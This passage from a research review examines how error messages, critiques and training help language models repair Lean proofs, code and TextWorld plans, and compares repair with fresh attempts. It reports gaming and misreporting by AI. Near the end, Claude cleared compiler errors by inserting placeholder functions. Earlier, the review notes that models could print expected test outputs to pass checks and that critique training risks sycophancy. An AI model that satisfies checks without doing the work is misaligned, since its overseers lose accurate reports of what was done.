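| Original model, fresh attempts | 84.4% | 14.7% | 32 |
| Further training on complete proofs, fresh attempts | 84.8% | 12.5% | 28 |
| Original model, search with revision | 84.0% | 25.6% | 46 |
| Further training that included revision, search with revision | 84.4% | 30.3% | 63 |

Even before further training, the original model solved 14 more PutnamBench problems using search with revision than using fresh attempts. Lin and colleagues had already trained this model to revise. Further training added 17 solved problems. More training on complete proofs did not help fresh attempts, so additional training alone does not explain the result.

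The low baseline is one weakness. Lin and colleagues reported 43 solved problems with 32 fresh attempts, while the same model solved only 32 here with 64 attempts. A newer version of Lean may explain the difference, and error messages could be unusually helpful to a model working in an unfamiliar version. Still, 63 solved problems is well above either figure.

Revision made no difference on MiniF2F, where the model already solved most problems in a few fresh attempts. Li and colleagues explain this by assuming, as a simplification, that each fresh attempt succeeds with one fixed probability and each revision with another. Revision then helps only if its probability is higher. Suppose a fresh proof succeeds 0.1% of the time and a revision 1% of the time. Sixty-four fresh attempts would have a 6% chance of solving the problem, while five fresh attempts and 59 revisions would have a 45% chance.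 On an easy problem, a fresh attempt may be more likely to succeed than a revision of a bad proof.

Most revisions failed even after training. On the hardest MiniF2F problems, the trained Goedel model removed 4.0% of "failed to synthesize" errors (Lean could not infer a required property), 1.4% of unknown identifier errors, and 0.3% of "unsolved goals" errors. The search succeeded by making many revisions, each with a small chance of working.

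Token use also differed greatly from that in Li and Li's loops. With 256 attempts per problem on PutnamBench, search with revision solved 104 problems and fresh attempts solved 41, and each used about 980 million tokens in total. The revision prompts were longer, but the model's outputs were only about a third as long. Seeing a failed proof is therefore not always a disadvantage. Training, the shorter history and the occasional fresh start may all have helped, but the study does not separate their effects.

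The placement of the error messages probably mattered too. In a smaller test, a 7-billion-parameter prover solved 277 of 477 problems with two fresh attempts. After two rounds of training on revision data, it used one fresh attempt and one revision instead, and solved 284 when the errors appeared beside the relevant lines but 246 when they came at the end of the proof.

In *Pythagoras-Prover*, Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue for fresh attempts on the grounds that revisions often keep an early mistake. Their 32B prover solved 88 PutnamBench problems with 1,024 fresh attempts. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 86 with revision, using a similar estimated amount of compute to generate the proofs. But the two provers were trained differently, so the similar scores don't show how much revision helped. Both scores are far below those of proprietary systems, which now solve nearly all of PutnamBench.

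Repairing a single step avoids reusing a whole failed proof. In *Fix, Not Just Resample*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had a small model propose several next steps at each point in a proof. When Lean rejected a step, a larger model tried to correct it. That model came from *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (2026), whose training examples pair a failed proof, its error and the unproved goal with a correction. With five proposals at each point, one repair per rejected step raised the share of 1,990 theorems proved from 29.9% to 33.5% and the average time per theorem from 116 to 192 seconds. Eight proposals without repair proved 34.8% in an average of 201 seconds, so more fresh proposals did at least as well as repair in about the same time.

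## How far better feedback can make up for a weaker model

DeepSeek-Prover might have fixed its proof if Lean's error message had given the renamed lemma's new name. If better messages can help like this in general, engineers could lower the capability threshold without changing the model. Several research groups have tested this by varying the message while keeping the model the same.

### A list of permitted commands

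*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) used 50 small games in TextWorld, a simulated world in which the player types commands such as "go east". Each game had three rooms, four objects and a goal that took two steps. The model wrote a plan of up to four commands, and the software ran it from the start of the game. If the plan failed, the software returned it to the model with a message about the failure. The model could be called four times in total, which allowed up to three retries.

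| Message after a failed plan | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The number of the invalid command | 28% | 16% |
| Its location and the command itself | 36% | 18% |
| Location, command and permitted alternatives, in prose | 70% | 58% |
| The same, in labelled fields | 72% | 58% |

Success rose by 44 points for the 14B model and 42 points for the 8B model from the first row to the last. Listing the alternatives accounted for 36 of those points for the 14B model and 40 for the 8B model. Labelled fields worked no better than prose.

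The feedback in the second row gave the models almost no new information, because the basic message already contained the number of the invalid command and the prompt already contained the plan. The location therefore had little chance to help, and it seems almost useless here.

Extra calls did not make up for leaving out the list. On 15 of the games, raising the limit from four calls to eight brought no further wins with the basic message. With the full message, the same increase took Llama from 9 wins to 11 and Qwen from 11 to 12.

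Ray and Goyal also report how many games each model won on its first call, which lets us calculate the share of failures each model repaired. Llama repaired 5% of its failures with the basic message and 51% with the full one, while Qwen went from 14% to 66%. Llama with the list did far better than the larger Qwen without it. But the list helped both models about equally, so Qwen's lead was 12 points with the basic message and 14 with the full one. Better feedback made up for the smaller model only when the larger model didn't get the same feedback.

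### Feedback or part of the answer

In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the second command failed. The full message listed 12 commands the game would accept at that point, including "take spork from type 4 chest". The model put that command in its next plan and won.

The list included the winning command in the exact wording the game required, so the message may have given away part of the answer. Whether it did depends partly on what information the verifier needed. The game software derives the list from its rules and the current position, without using the goal. Unlike a critique written from the correct solution, such a list doesn't require the answer, so engineers could build similar messages wherever a program can list the valid options, such as the columns of a database or the functions in a library.

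How far better feedback can make up for a weaker model also depends on how much of the problem remains after the model has read the message. In a game with a two-step goal, one correct command can be half the solution. Still, a model picking at random from a list of 12 commands, without repeats, would find a particular one within three retries only 25% of the time. Both models did much better than that, so they probably chose with the goal in mind, although some lists may have been shorter, which would make guessing easier.

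In Schepanowski and Ling's 8-puzzle test, by contrast, the models solved no puzzles even with a list of legal moves, probably because their main difficulty was choosing among those moves. In TextWorld, the models often seemed to know roughly what to do but not which commands the game would accept.

The remaining failures fit this explanation. With the basic message, 35 of Qwen's 36 failed games and 41 of Llama's 42 ended with an invalid command. With the alternatives in prose, only 2 of Qwen's 15 and 4 of Llama's 21 did. Giving the alternatives removed nearly all the invalid commands, and most of the other failures were presumably valid plans that did not win.

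Every retry in the experiment included the rejected plan. A new attempt with the same list but without that plan would show whether the models needed to see the rejected plan or only needed to learn the game's vocabulary.

### The location of the error

Telling a model where its mistake is reveals less of the answer than giving it a list of alternatives. In *LLMs Cannot Find Reasoning Errors, but Can Correct Them!*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested separately whether models could find mistakes and whether they could correct them. The models did poorly at finding the first mistake in step-by-step solutions, even on simple tasks where the mistake was unambiguous. When the researchers told the models where the mistake was, accuracy rose on all five reasoning tasks.

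In the second test, the software kept the steps before the mistake, and the model wrote a new step and continued from there, so it did not have to interpret a message. This also removed the mistaken step from the prompt, which probably reduced anchoring. Some of the gain may come from that rather than from being given the mistake's location. But in the chip-design experiment by Wang and colleagues, the bug's location helped all three models even though the faulty design stayed in the prompt.

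### Six kinds of feedback on faulty code

*FeedbackEval* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of feedback on 572 faulty Python programs. The tasks came from HumanEval; CoderEval, whose functions depend on other code in real projects; and SWE-Bench-verified, a set of real bug reports. Each model had one attempt to repair each faulty program, so the success rates below are shares of failures repaired.

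| Model | Bare notice | Static analysis | Critique without the solution | Test results | Critique with the solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.2% | 56.0% | 57.3% | 66.9% | 68.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.6% | 51.6% | 53.0% | 61.8% | 64.7% |
| GPT-4o | 52.4% | 47.7% | 47.3% | 55.8% | 62.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 48.7% | 44.7% | 43.8% | 52.9% | 59.8% |
| GLM-4 | 46.4% | 45.8% | 42.5% | 52.3% | 58.9% |

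The bare notice stated only that the code was wrong and needed fixing, so it serves as a placebo. Two kinds of real feedback did worse than this placebo for every model. One was static analysis, in which a program checks the code for possible errors and poor style without running it. In one example, a function call had too many arguments. The analyser reported unused arguments, and the model's repair kept the faulty call. The test results identified the mismatch, and the model fixed it.

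The other was a critique from GPT-4o-mini, which is probably a weaker programmer than any of the five models. The same critic's critiques became the most useful single kind of feedback in the table when it could see a correct program. The improvement came from knowing the solution, since the critic was no better at writing advice. Combining this critique with the bare notice, static analysis and test results did only slightly better on average, at 63.6% against 62.9% for the critique alone.

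Unlike the list in TextWorld, critiques based on the solution also narrowed the gap between models. Compared with the bare notice, these critiques added 12.5 points for GLM-4 and 11.1 for Qwen, but only 7.1 to 9.8 for the three stronger models. The spread between the best and worst model fell from 13.8 points to 9.8. With test results the spread was 14.6 points, so ordinary diagnostics did not help the weaker models catch up. DeepSeek-R1, the strongest model, gained the most from test results.

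Even the best critiques left many programs broken. On CoderEval, three rounds of critiques based on the solution brought the models to between 47% and 58%. Dai and colleagues did not compare repair with fresh attempts, so their results show which messages helped repair most, but not whether repair was the better strategy.

### Short corrections from users

People who use chatbots often write corrections such as "other way around" or "you forgot to import json". *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested whether such messages help a model revise its answer, using Gemini 3 Flash as the large model and Qwen3-8B as the small one. Each model revised the same faulty answers with and without the user's message, so a second try alone cannot explain any difference between the two revisions.

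In 1,000 cases from real conversations, the small model resolved 26% of the users' complaints without feedback and 53% with it. The large model resolved 70% without feedback and 89% with it. The small model gained more percentage points (27 against 19), but feedback helped the large model with a larger share of the cases it could not resolve without it, about 63% compared with about 36% for the small model.

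A more controlled test suggests why. The researchers took good answers to hard questions, had a model insert one error into each, and wrote three kinds of messages.

| What the user's message contained | Large model | Small model | Extra share resolved, large | Extra share resolved, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 86.3% | 49.2% | – | – |
| Only that something was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% | 25% | 20% |
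| What was wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% | 47% | 33% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% | 68% | 62% |

The last two columns divide each gain by the share of errors that the model left in place without a message. By this measure, the small model did almost as well as the large one when the message contained the fix. It fell further behind when the message identified the problem but not the fix, as one would expect if it had more trouble working out a fix itself. The large model left few errors in place without a message, so its shares for the two weaker messages are based on only about 55 errors.

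Real users often complain without giving a correction, which may explain why the small model lagged so much in real conversations. The figures for those conversations are also less reliable. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision had dealt with the complaint. Its agreement with human annotators was 0.81 for the inserted errors but only 0.24 for the real complaints, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A revision written without the user's message could also have fixed a different fault from the one the user meant.

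A useful correction can also be lost if the verifier does not recognise the improvement. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to pick the better revision in real conversations where only the revision made with feedback had resolved the complaint. It chose correctly in 54% of the small model's cases and 34% of the large model's. In a related test on the inserted errors, Gemini 3 Flash was less accurate at judging errors that it could not itself fix without feedback. A wrapper that lets a similar model choose between versions may therefore discard the repairs that most depended on feedback.

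### Ten rounds with a critic that knows the answer

Olausson and colleagues found that critiques from a stronger model greatly improved a weaker model's code repairs. *FEEDBACK FRICTION* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave its critic, GPT-4.1 mini, a further advantage by showing it the correct answer and, where one existed, a full worked solution. The critic explained what was wrong with each failed answer, and software replaced the final answer with "[masked]" wherever it appeared. The solver then tried again, with all its earlier answers and their critiques in the prompt, for up to ten rounds.

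The solvers were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. The nine sets of problems included AIME competition mathematics, trivia, multiplication, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

All the solvers improved, mostly in the first two to four rounds, then levelled off below what Jiang and colleagues call the target accuracy, which is the accuracy of an ideal model that makes full use of every critique. The target is below 100% only because some critiques are faulty. To separate failures caused by faulty critiques from the rest, Jiang and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini to classify the cause of each failure from the record of the unsolved problem. Its classifications matched those of human annotators on 96% of a sample.

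Suppose a model has solved 80 of 100 problems after ten rounds. If the critiques were sound on 14 of the other 20 and faulty on 6, this definition implies a target of 94%, and the model is 14 points short. For the two versions of Claude, most of the remaining failures followed sound critiques:

| Problem set | Claude 3.7 | Claude 3.7 with extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 100% | 100% |
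| GPQA | 100% | 85.7% |
| TriviaQA | 72.4% | 71.7% |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice, many subjects) | 64.6% | 62.8% |

The best models ended 15–25% below the target on AIME and 3–8% below it on GPQA. AIME has only 30 problems, so the gap there is a handful of problems.

Better critiques still helped a great deal. With them, Maverick scored 73.3% on AIME and 96.5% on GPQA, 26.7 and 10.6 points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. Scout gained 33.3 and 13.1 points, and Llama 3.3 gained 26.7 and 6.6.

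The target is demanding because it is based on the assumption that a sound critique is enough to solve any problem. A student can receive a perfect comment on a hard proof and still be unable to finish it. Jiang and colleagues call the remaining failures "feedback resistance", but the term covers both models that ignored the critique and models that could not carry it out.

Lack of ability cannot fully explain the models' remaining errors on GPQA. A solver that never repeated a rejected option would answer every question correctly by its fourth attempt, even if it knew no science. Yet Maverick reached only about 86% in ten rounds when told just that its answers were wrong. On multiple-choice questions generally, the models often kept returning to one or two options that the feedback had already ruled out. This simple form of anchoring affected models much larger than the code models in Verma's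 and İşcan's experiments.

### Why the models stopped improving

Jiang and colleagues tested several possible causes. Resistance was not predicted by familiarity with the topic, which they measured by how many people read the Wikipedia pages about the people and things in each question. Longer problems did not cause more resistance either, since Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit. The solvers also mostly got stuck on different questions. Of the 29 GPQA questions that at least one Llama model failed, only two were failed by all three.

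Only one measure of confidence, semantic entropy, predicted resistance to correction. The average probability that a model gave to the words of its answer had no clear relation to later improvement. To compute semantic entropy, researchers sample several answers to the same question and group those with the same meaning. Entropy is low when nearly all the answers fall into one group. Jiang and colleagues found that models were harder to correct on questions with low entropy. These questions are difficult for any retry loop, because a fresh attempt would probably give the same wrong answer too.

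A model's statement that it understands an error is poor evidence that it can fix the error. When asked, the models answered more than 95% of the time that they understood the feedback and had changed their view. For example, one geometry problem was to find the chance that a random point in a rectangle is closer to the centre than to any corner, which is 1/2. Scout answered 1/4 because it treated the region around the centre as a smaller rectangle. The critique explained that slanted lines bound the region. Scout replied that it agreed and had updated its approach, then described a square and answered 1/4 again.

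Two remedies that made the answers more varied had limited success. Raising the temperature a little each round changed the answers but seldom made them right. The researchers then drew 25 answers per round as well and discarded any the model had already given. This helped on both multiple-choice and open questions, but it required many more samples and the models still fell short of the target.

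Neither remedy discarded the failed answers and started over. Data on Llama 3.3 allow a rough comparison with doing so, because the researchers also drew 100 independent answers to each question. The table groups the MMLU-Pro questions by how often those answers were right. The last column uses the pass@k formula to estimate the chance that at least one of ten fresh attempts is right.

| Independent answers that were right | Questions | Right after the critiques | Predicted for ten fresh attempts |
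|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 257 | 69.6% | at most 65% |
| 10–20% | 45 | 80.0% | 65–89% |
| 20–60% | 155 | 91.0% | 89–100% |
| Over 60% | 732 | 99.7% | practically 100% |

If we take the middle of each ten-point band in the third row, fresh attempts would be expected to solve about 98% of the questions, leaving about three unsolved. The loop left 14 unsolved. On questions that Llama could often answer unaided, ten rounds of advice from a critic that knew the answer probably did worse than fresh attempts. The comparison is approximate because the loop ran at temperature zero.

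The critiques clearly helped on the hardest questions. Accuracy rose from 4% to 75% on 122 trivia questions that Llama had answered correctly in under 10% of independent attempts, and from 5% to 73% on 360 multiplication problems that met the same criterion. Neither task had answer options, so these gains didn't come from eliminating wrong ones, as part of the gain on MMLU-Pro could have. For trivia, however, a good hint about a name is close to giving the answer.

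### What a message can supply

A message can supply information the model lacks, such as which commands exist, where the error is or how to fix it. This can help a weak model at least as much as a strong one. But the verifier needs more information to write a message that leaves less for the model to work out. In some settings, a program can easily list the valid options. The other messages that helped weak models most came from a critic or user who already had the correction.

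Feedback cannot make up for a step that the model is unable to carry out. Jiang and colleagues also tested multiplication in which the solver had to treat the numbers as hexadecimal (base 16). For this task, they hid only the final sum and let the critic reveal the intermediate products, so the solver may only have had to add them up. No model exceeded 20% after ten rounds, although both versions of Claude became almost perfect at ordinary five-digit multiplication. The critic's own mistakes in hexadecimal explain part of the difference, but the models also fell short of a target adjusted for those mistakes. As with Mystery Blocksworld, unfamiliar rules made even detailed feedback hard to use.

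Better feedback also does not reliably stop a model from returning to its previous answer. The models that kept choosing rejected options already had enough information about the subject. Removing the failed answer from the prompt is easier than writing a better critique, and it may work better on problems the model can sometimes solve.

Finally, a verifier can only give feedback on errors it detects. Ray and Goyal tried their system on 15 HumanEval tasks with one visible test each. Qwen passed the visible test on every task, so the retry loop never ran, even though one of its programs failed the full set of tests.

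## Training models to use feedback

Besides improving the messages a model receives, developers can train it to respond to ordinary error messages, as some have done with Lean provers that revise their own proofs. Such training usually makes a model better at the task overall, so a higher score afterwards doesn't prove that it has learned to use feedback. A more informative test measures both fresh attempts and repair, before and after training, at a matched budget. If the training taught something specific to feedback, repair should improve more than fresh attempts.

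### A coding dialogue with hidden tests

Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RLEF*, trained two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. The problems came from CodeContests, a set of difficult programming-competition problems. Each problem started a short dialogue:

1. The model reads the problem and writes a Python program.
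2. Software runs the program on a few public tests.
3. If a test fails, the software adds a message to the dialogue with the input and what went wrong, such as a wrong output or a crash, and asks for another try. The model sees all its earlier programs and the messages about them.
4. The dialogue ends when a program passes the public tests or after three programs.
5. The software runs the last program on hidden tests as well. The reward is 1 if it passes every test and −1 if it fails any. A response without valid code costs 0.2.
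6. The training algorithm adjusts the model, with a penalty for moving too far from the original.

The hidden tests guard against a model learning to print the expected outputs shown in the messages, which would pass the public tests without solving the problem. The reward depends on the last program, so a correct third attempt earns as much as a correct first one.

### Before and after training

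Gehring and colleagues compared repair with fresh attempts, allowing three programs per problem for each method and scoring one of the three. The table gives the share of CodeContests test problems solved.

| Model | Fresh attempts | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, before training | 11.8% | 10.5% |
| Llama 8B, after training | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| Llama 70B, before training | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| Llama 70B, after training | 30.3% | 40.1% |
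| GPT-4o, for comparison | 25.3% | 24.3% |

Before training, repair worked about as well as fresh attempts for both Llama models. After training, repair led by 6.3 points for the 8B model and 9.8 points for the 70B model. The 8B model became slightly worse at fresh attempts, so better programming in general can't explain its improvement at repair. That decline does inflate the 6.3-point lead, since the trained model's repairs were 4.2 points ahead of the original model's fresh attempts.

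In a second comparison, Gehring and colleagues trained the models with the same kind of reward on single programs, without any dialogue, and then tested them in the dialogue. The 70B model reached 32.9%, so ordinary practice on the problems accounts for about five points of its gain at repair and practice with feedback for about seven. The 8B model reached only 10.9%, barely above its original score, so nearly all of its gain depended on training in the dialogue.

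Even after training, the 8B model solved far fewer problems than the untrained 70B model, and the 70B model gained more than twice as many points from training. The gains were smaller with a larger budget. With 100 programs per problem and ten submissions, training raised the 8B model from 24.8% to 28.7% and the 70B model from 50.3% to 54.5%. Gehring and colleagues think this is because reinforcement learning made the outputs less varied, which matters more when a model has many attempts.

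The skill carried over unevenly to easier problems. On HumanEval+, the 8B model's repairs went from 1.4 points behind fresh attempts to 2.0 points ahead. The 70B model's repairs rose from 75.0% to 80.4%, but its fresh attempts rose by the same amount, so there is no sign that it used feedback better. On MBPP+, repair's lead over fresh attempts grew for both models.

### Feedback from an unrelated problem

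A model could do better in the dialogue without using the feedback messages, by varying its programs more. To check this, Gehring and colleagues gave the trained models placebo feedback. They took a faulty program for a different problem, ran it on that problem's tests, and inserted the resulting message into the dialogue. The dialogue still ended when the model's own program passed the public tests for the problem it was solving, so only the content of the messages changed.

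The trained models repaired clearly fewer errors with the unrelated messages than with the real ones. The probability that a single dialogue ended in a correct program also fell, and it fell further when the models got more turns. But the probability that at least one of ten dialogues succeeded fell only slightly, so the models could still find many of the solutions by trying different programs.

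This is good evidence that the trained models used what the messages said, but the test may exaggerate how much the real messages helped. The unrelated messages gave inputs and outputs from other problems, which could mislead the models because training had taught them to treat such messages as facts about their own programs. Telling the models only that their programs had failed would show how well they did without misleading information.

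Part of the improvement probably came from less anchoring. Before training, the models often returned the same program even after receiving a message about its errors. After training, they made larger changes between attempts, which would help even if the messages were useless.

Gehring and colleagues also trained an 8B model that never saw test results and was only asked to try again. It solved 10.9% of the test problems, compared with 16.0% for the model trained with messages. The difference is not due to the messages alone, because the model without messages always had to write three programs, even if an earlier one had passed the public tests, so it could replace a correct program with a wrong one.

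A model can sometimes use a feedback message without being trained to. The 2023 paper *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* reports a similar test of CodeGen-Mono, a code model with 6.1 billion parameters. The model's chance of producing at least one correct repair in ten attempts fell from 13.8% with relevant written feedback to 4.0% with irrelevant feedback. However, written feedback can contain most of the fix, whereas a model given only a failed test must find the fix itself.

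### What training on examples missed

An alternative to reinforcement learning is supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate examples of successful repairs. Gehring and colleagues collected more than 300,000 successful dialogues from the 70B model and trained both the 8B and 70B models on them. Neither improved on the test problems, where the 8B model scored 10.0% and the 70B model 27.2%.

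Earlier projects had trained code models to repair programs because prompting alone often failed. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *LeDex* that prompting small open models to debug their own code works poorly, and they trained models to explain a wrong program before correcting it. Another system, CYCLE, trained models on failed programs and their test results. According to the survey *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), CYCLE also used masking to keep models from repeating their errors, so its developers had already tried to reduce anchoring through training.

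Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, identified two reasons why examples may not be enough. They asked Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and 1.5 Flash, which are not small models, to reconsider an answer without outside feedback.

The first reason is that the mistakes in the examples differ from those the trained model makes. In one experiment, supervised training on pairs of wrong and correct programs raised the share of another model's faulty programs that Gemini could repair from 47.3% to 59.8%. But when the trained model revised its own HumanEval programs, its score fell from 56.1% to 54.3%. With SCoRe, a reinforcement learning method developed by Kumar and colleagues, the model repaired about the same share of the other model's programs, 60.6%, but revising its own programs raised its score from 52.4% to 64.6%. SCoRe trains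 the model on mistakes it is currently making, so the examples continue to match its mistakes as it changes.

The second reason is that a model can learn to leave its answer alone. On MATH, supervised training mainly stopped Gemini from changing right answers to wrong ones and hardly increased the number of wrong answers it corrected. When the examples also included right answers that should stay the same, the trained model made neither kind of change. Ordinary reinforcement learning had a similar result, because a model also gets a high reward for giving a good first answer and not changing it. SCoRe counters this with a bonus for correcting a wrong answer and a penalty for changing a right answer to a wrong one. The coding dialogue in the Llama experiment probably doesn't need this bonus, because it continues only after a failed test and an unchanged program will fail again.

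Training on repairs can also improve first attempts more than it improves repair. *Dr. Boot* (Van der Vleuten, 2023) trained small code models on their own successful repairs. The models became better at writing programs in one attempt, but repairing programs was still probably worse than sampling the same number of new ones.

Training data, like prompts, can include a placebo, such as errors assigned to the wrong tasks. İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, trained small add-on sets of weights for code models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, using a few hundred examples at most. With four attempts per task, models trained on real errors solved eight hard tasks, as did the untrained models, while models trained on the placebo solved ten. The experiment was too small to show that error content is useless in training, and it counted only passes on public tests. But it gives no sign that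 a little supervised training lets very small models use errors they could not use before.

### Learning from a teacher

Failed tests are available only where software can run the answer. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) used written critiques instead, which also work for mathematics and puzzles. After each wrong answer, a second model acting as a teacher explained the error. The teacher could see the reference solution or test results but was told not to reveal the answer. An automatic check found that it revealed the answer in about 0.3% of cases.

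In tests before any training, GPT-5 and three sizes of Gemini 2.5 all left many problems unsolved, even after several critiques. The problems covered hard mathematics, abstract puzzles, competitive programming and general reasoning. Larger Gemini models tended to do better than smaller ones, and GPT-5 consistently did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These results count a problem as solved once any attempt is right, and the study did not test fresh attempts made without critiques. The larger models may therefore have benefited more from the extra attempts than from the critiques. The most informative case is HardMath2, a set of graduate-level applied mathematics problems. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro started at almost the same accuracy, but GPT-5 solved more over the rounds. This suggests that models with similar first-attempt accuracy can differ in how well they use feedback, although GPT-5 may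 also have varied its attempts more.

Klissarov and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train models in the same kind of dialogue. The student received a reward of 1 for reaching the right answer and 0 if it ran out of turns. The teacher could be the same model as the student, because it was given the solution and so didn't have to be more capable.

They compared this with supervised training and with reinforcement learning on single answers. All three methods improved the first attempts of Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, on competition mathematics by about the same amount. Only the model trained in dialogue increased its lead with each round of feedback. As with the 8B Llama model, dialogue training seems to have taught something separate from solving problems in one attempt.

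The same training brought Gemini 2.5 Flash almost level with the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on HardMath2 after several rounds, though Pro had not received this training.

Flash practised only on mathematics, so the researchers could test whether the skill carried over to other subjects. In three of these tests it again received critiques from a teacher:

| Task | Original Flash | Trained on single answers | Trained in dialogue |
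|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI) | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Competitive programming (Codeforces) | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Language puzzles (Linguini) | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |

Training in dialogue helped on all three tasks, while training on single answers made almost no difference. The average gain of seven points came mostly from the language puzzles, and the other two tasks each gained between three and four points.

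Flash also improved on eight of ten interactive tasks without a teacher, such as poker and maze navigation, but three tasks account for more than four-fifths of the total gain. On one of those three, decoding circuits, training on single answers had helped even more. On code editing, the task most like program repair, the score fell from 21.3 to 18.7. The skill seems to transfer, but not reliably enough to assume that training a model on mathematics will make it better at fixing software.

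The sample conversations suggest that reduced anchoring was again part of the change. On one differential equation problem, the original Flash defended its wrong answer after the first critique and repeated it after the second. The trained model changed its approach after each critique and reached the right answer on its third attempt.

The researchers also trained a student to predict the teacher's critiques, then had it critique its own answers without seeing the solution. These self-critiques worked better than critiques from a teacher that knew the solution. By then, therefore, the students were not limited by lack of access to the answer, and some of the benefit of a critique may come from prompting another serious attempt.

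Training a model to accept criticism could make it accept wrong criticism too often. Klissarov and colleagues raise the related possibility of sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user at the expense of accuracy. Their training gives some reason for concern because the teacher gave feedback only after a wrong answer, so the student never practiced keeping a right answer after a mistaken critique. A model needs to do this when a guard wrongly rejects its output.

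### Compiler errors in the port of Bun

Current models can work through errors on a much larger scale than in any of these experiments. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translated Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. The original had about 535,000 lines of code. This is not an independent account, because Jarred Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, the maker of Claude.

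Sumner and Claude wrote a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. Copies of Claude then translated all 1,448 files without compiling them, and none of the code worked. After they reorganised the code into about 100 packages, the Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors.

Software saved these errors to files and divided them among 64 copies of Claude. For each package, one copy fixed the errors, two others looked for faults in the changes, and a fourth applied their corrections. In an ordinary retry loop, the model's code is compiled again after every edit. These copies could not run the compiler because they would have interfered with one another, so each worked through a saved list of errors instead.

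Once the code compiled, each fix then started from the saved error output of a failed test and went through the same kind of review. Within two days of the first full test run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version after the whole test suite passed on all six supported platforms.

The compiler and tests could accept incorrect code, and Claude sometimes satisfied them without doing the work. At one stage it removed compiler errors by replacing the faulty functions with placeholders. Sumner then told the copies of Claude reviewing the code to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. Reviewers also caught memory errors in code that compiled. Even so, 19 known faults got through. In one, a necessary step was inside a check that Rust leaves out of release builds, so the program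 worked in testing but failed for users.

Starting over is unrealistic for a program this large. If each of the 1,448 files independently had a 99% chance of being right, a fresh translation of the whole program would be right about once in two million attempts. Error messages let Claude keep the files that worked and change the rest. But this benefit comes from knowing where the faults are, and Claude could have had it without learning anything from the messages' explanations, by translating each faulty file afresh.

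We therefore can't tell from this account how much the content of the errors helped. Claude also had the original program as a guide to the correct behaviour, a test suite with more than a million checks, several reviewers, and an engineer who watched the work and changed the instructions when something went wrong. The port cost about $165,000 in computation at list prices, enough for a great many attempts. A stronger model might have made fewer errors and needed less information from each error message.

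The compiler stage would have suited a controlled test because it consisted of thousands of small, similar repairs. Some copies of Claude could have received the full error messages, others only the names of the faulty files, and others the original Zig files to translate again. Running the same test with a weaker model would show whether how much the error messages help depends on the model's capability.
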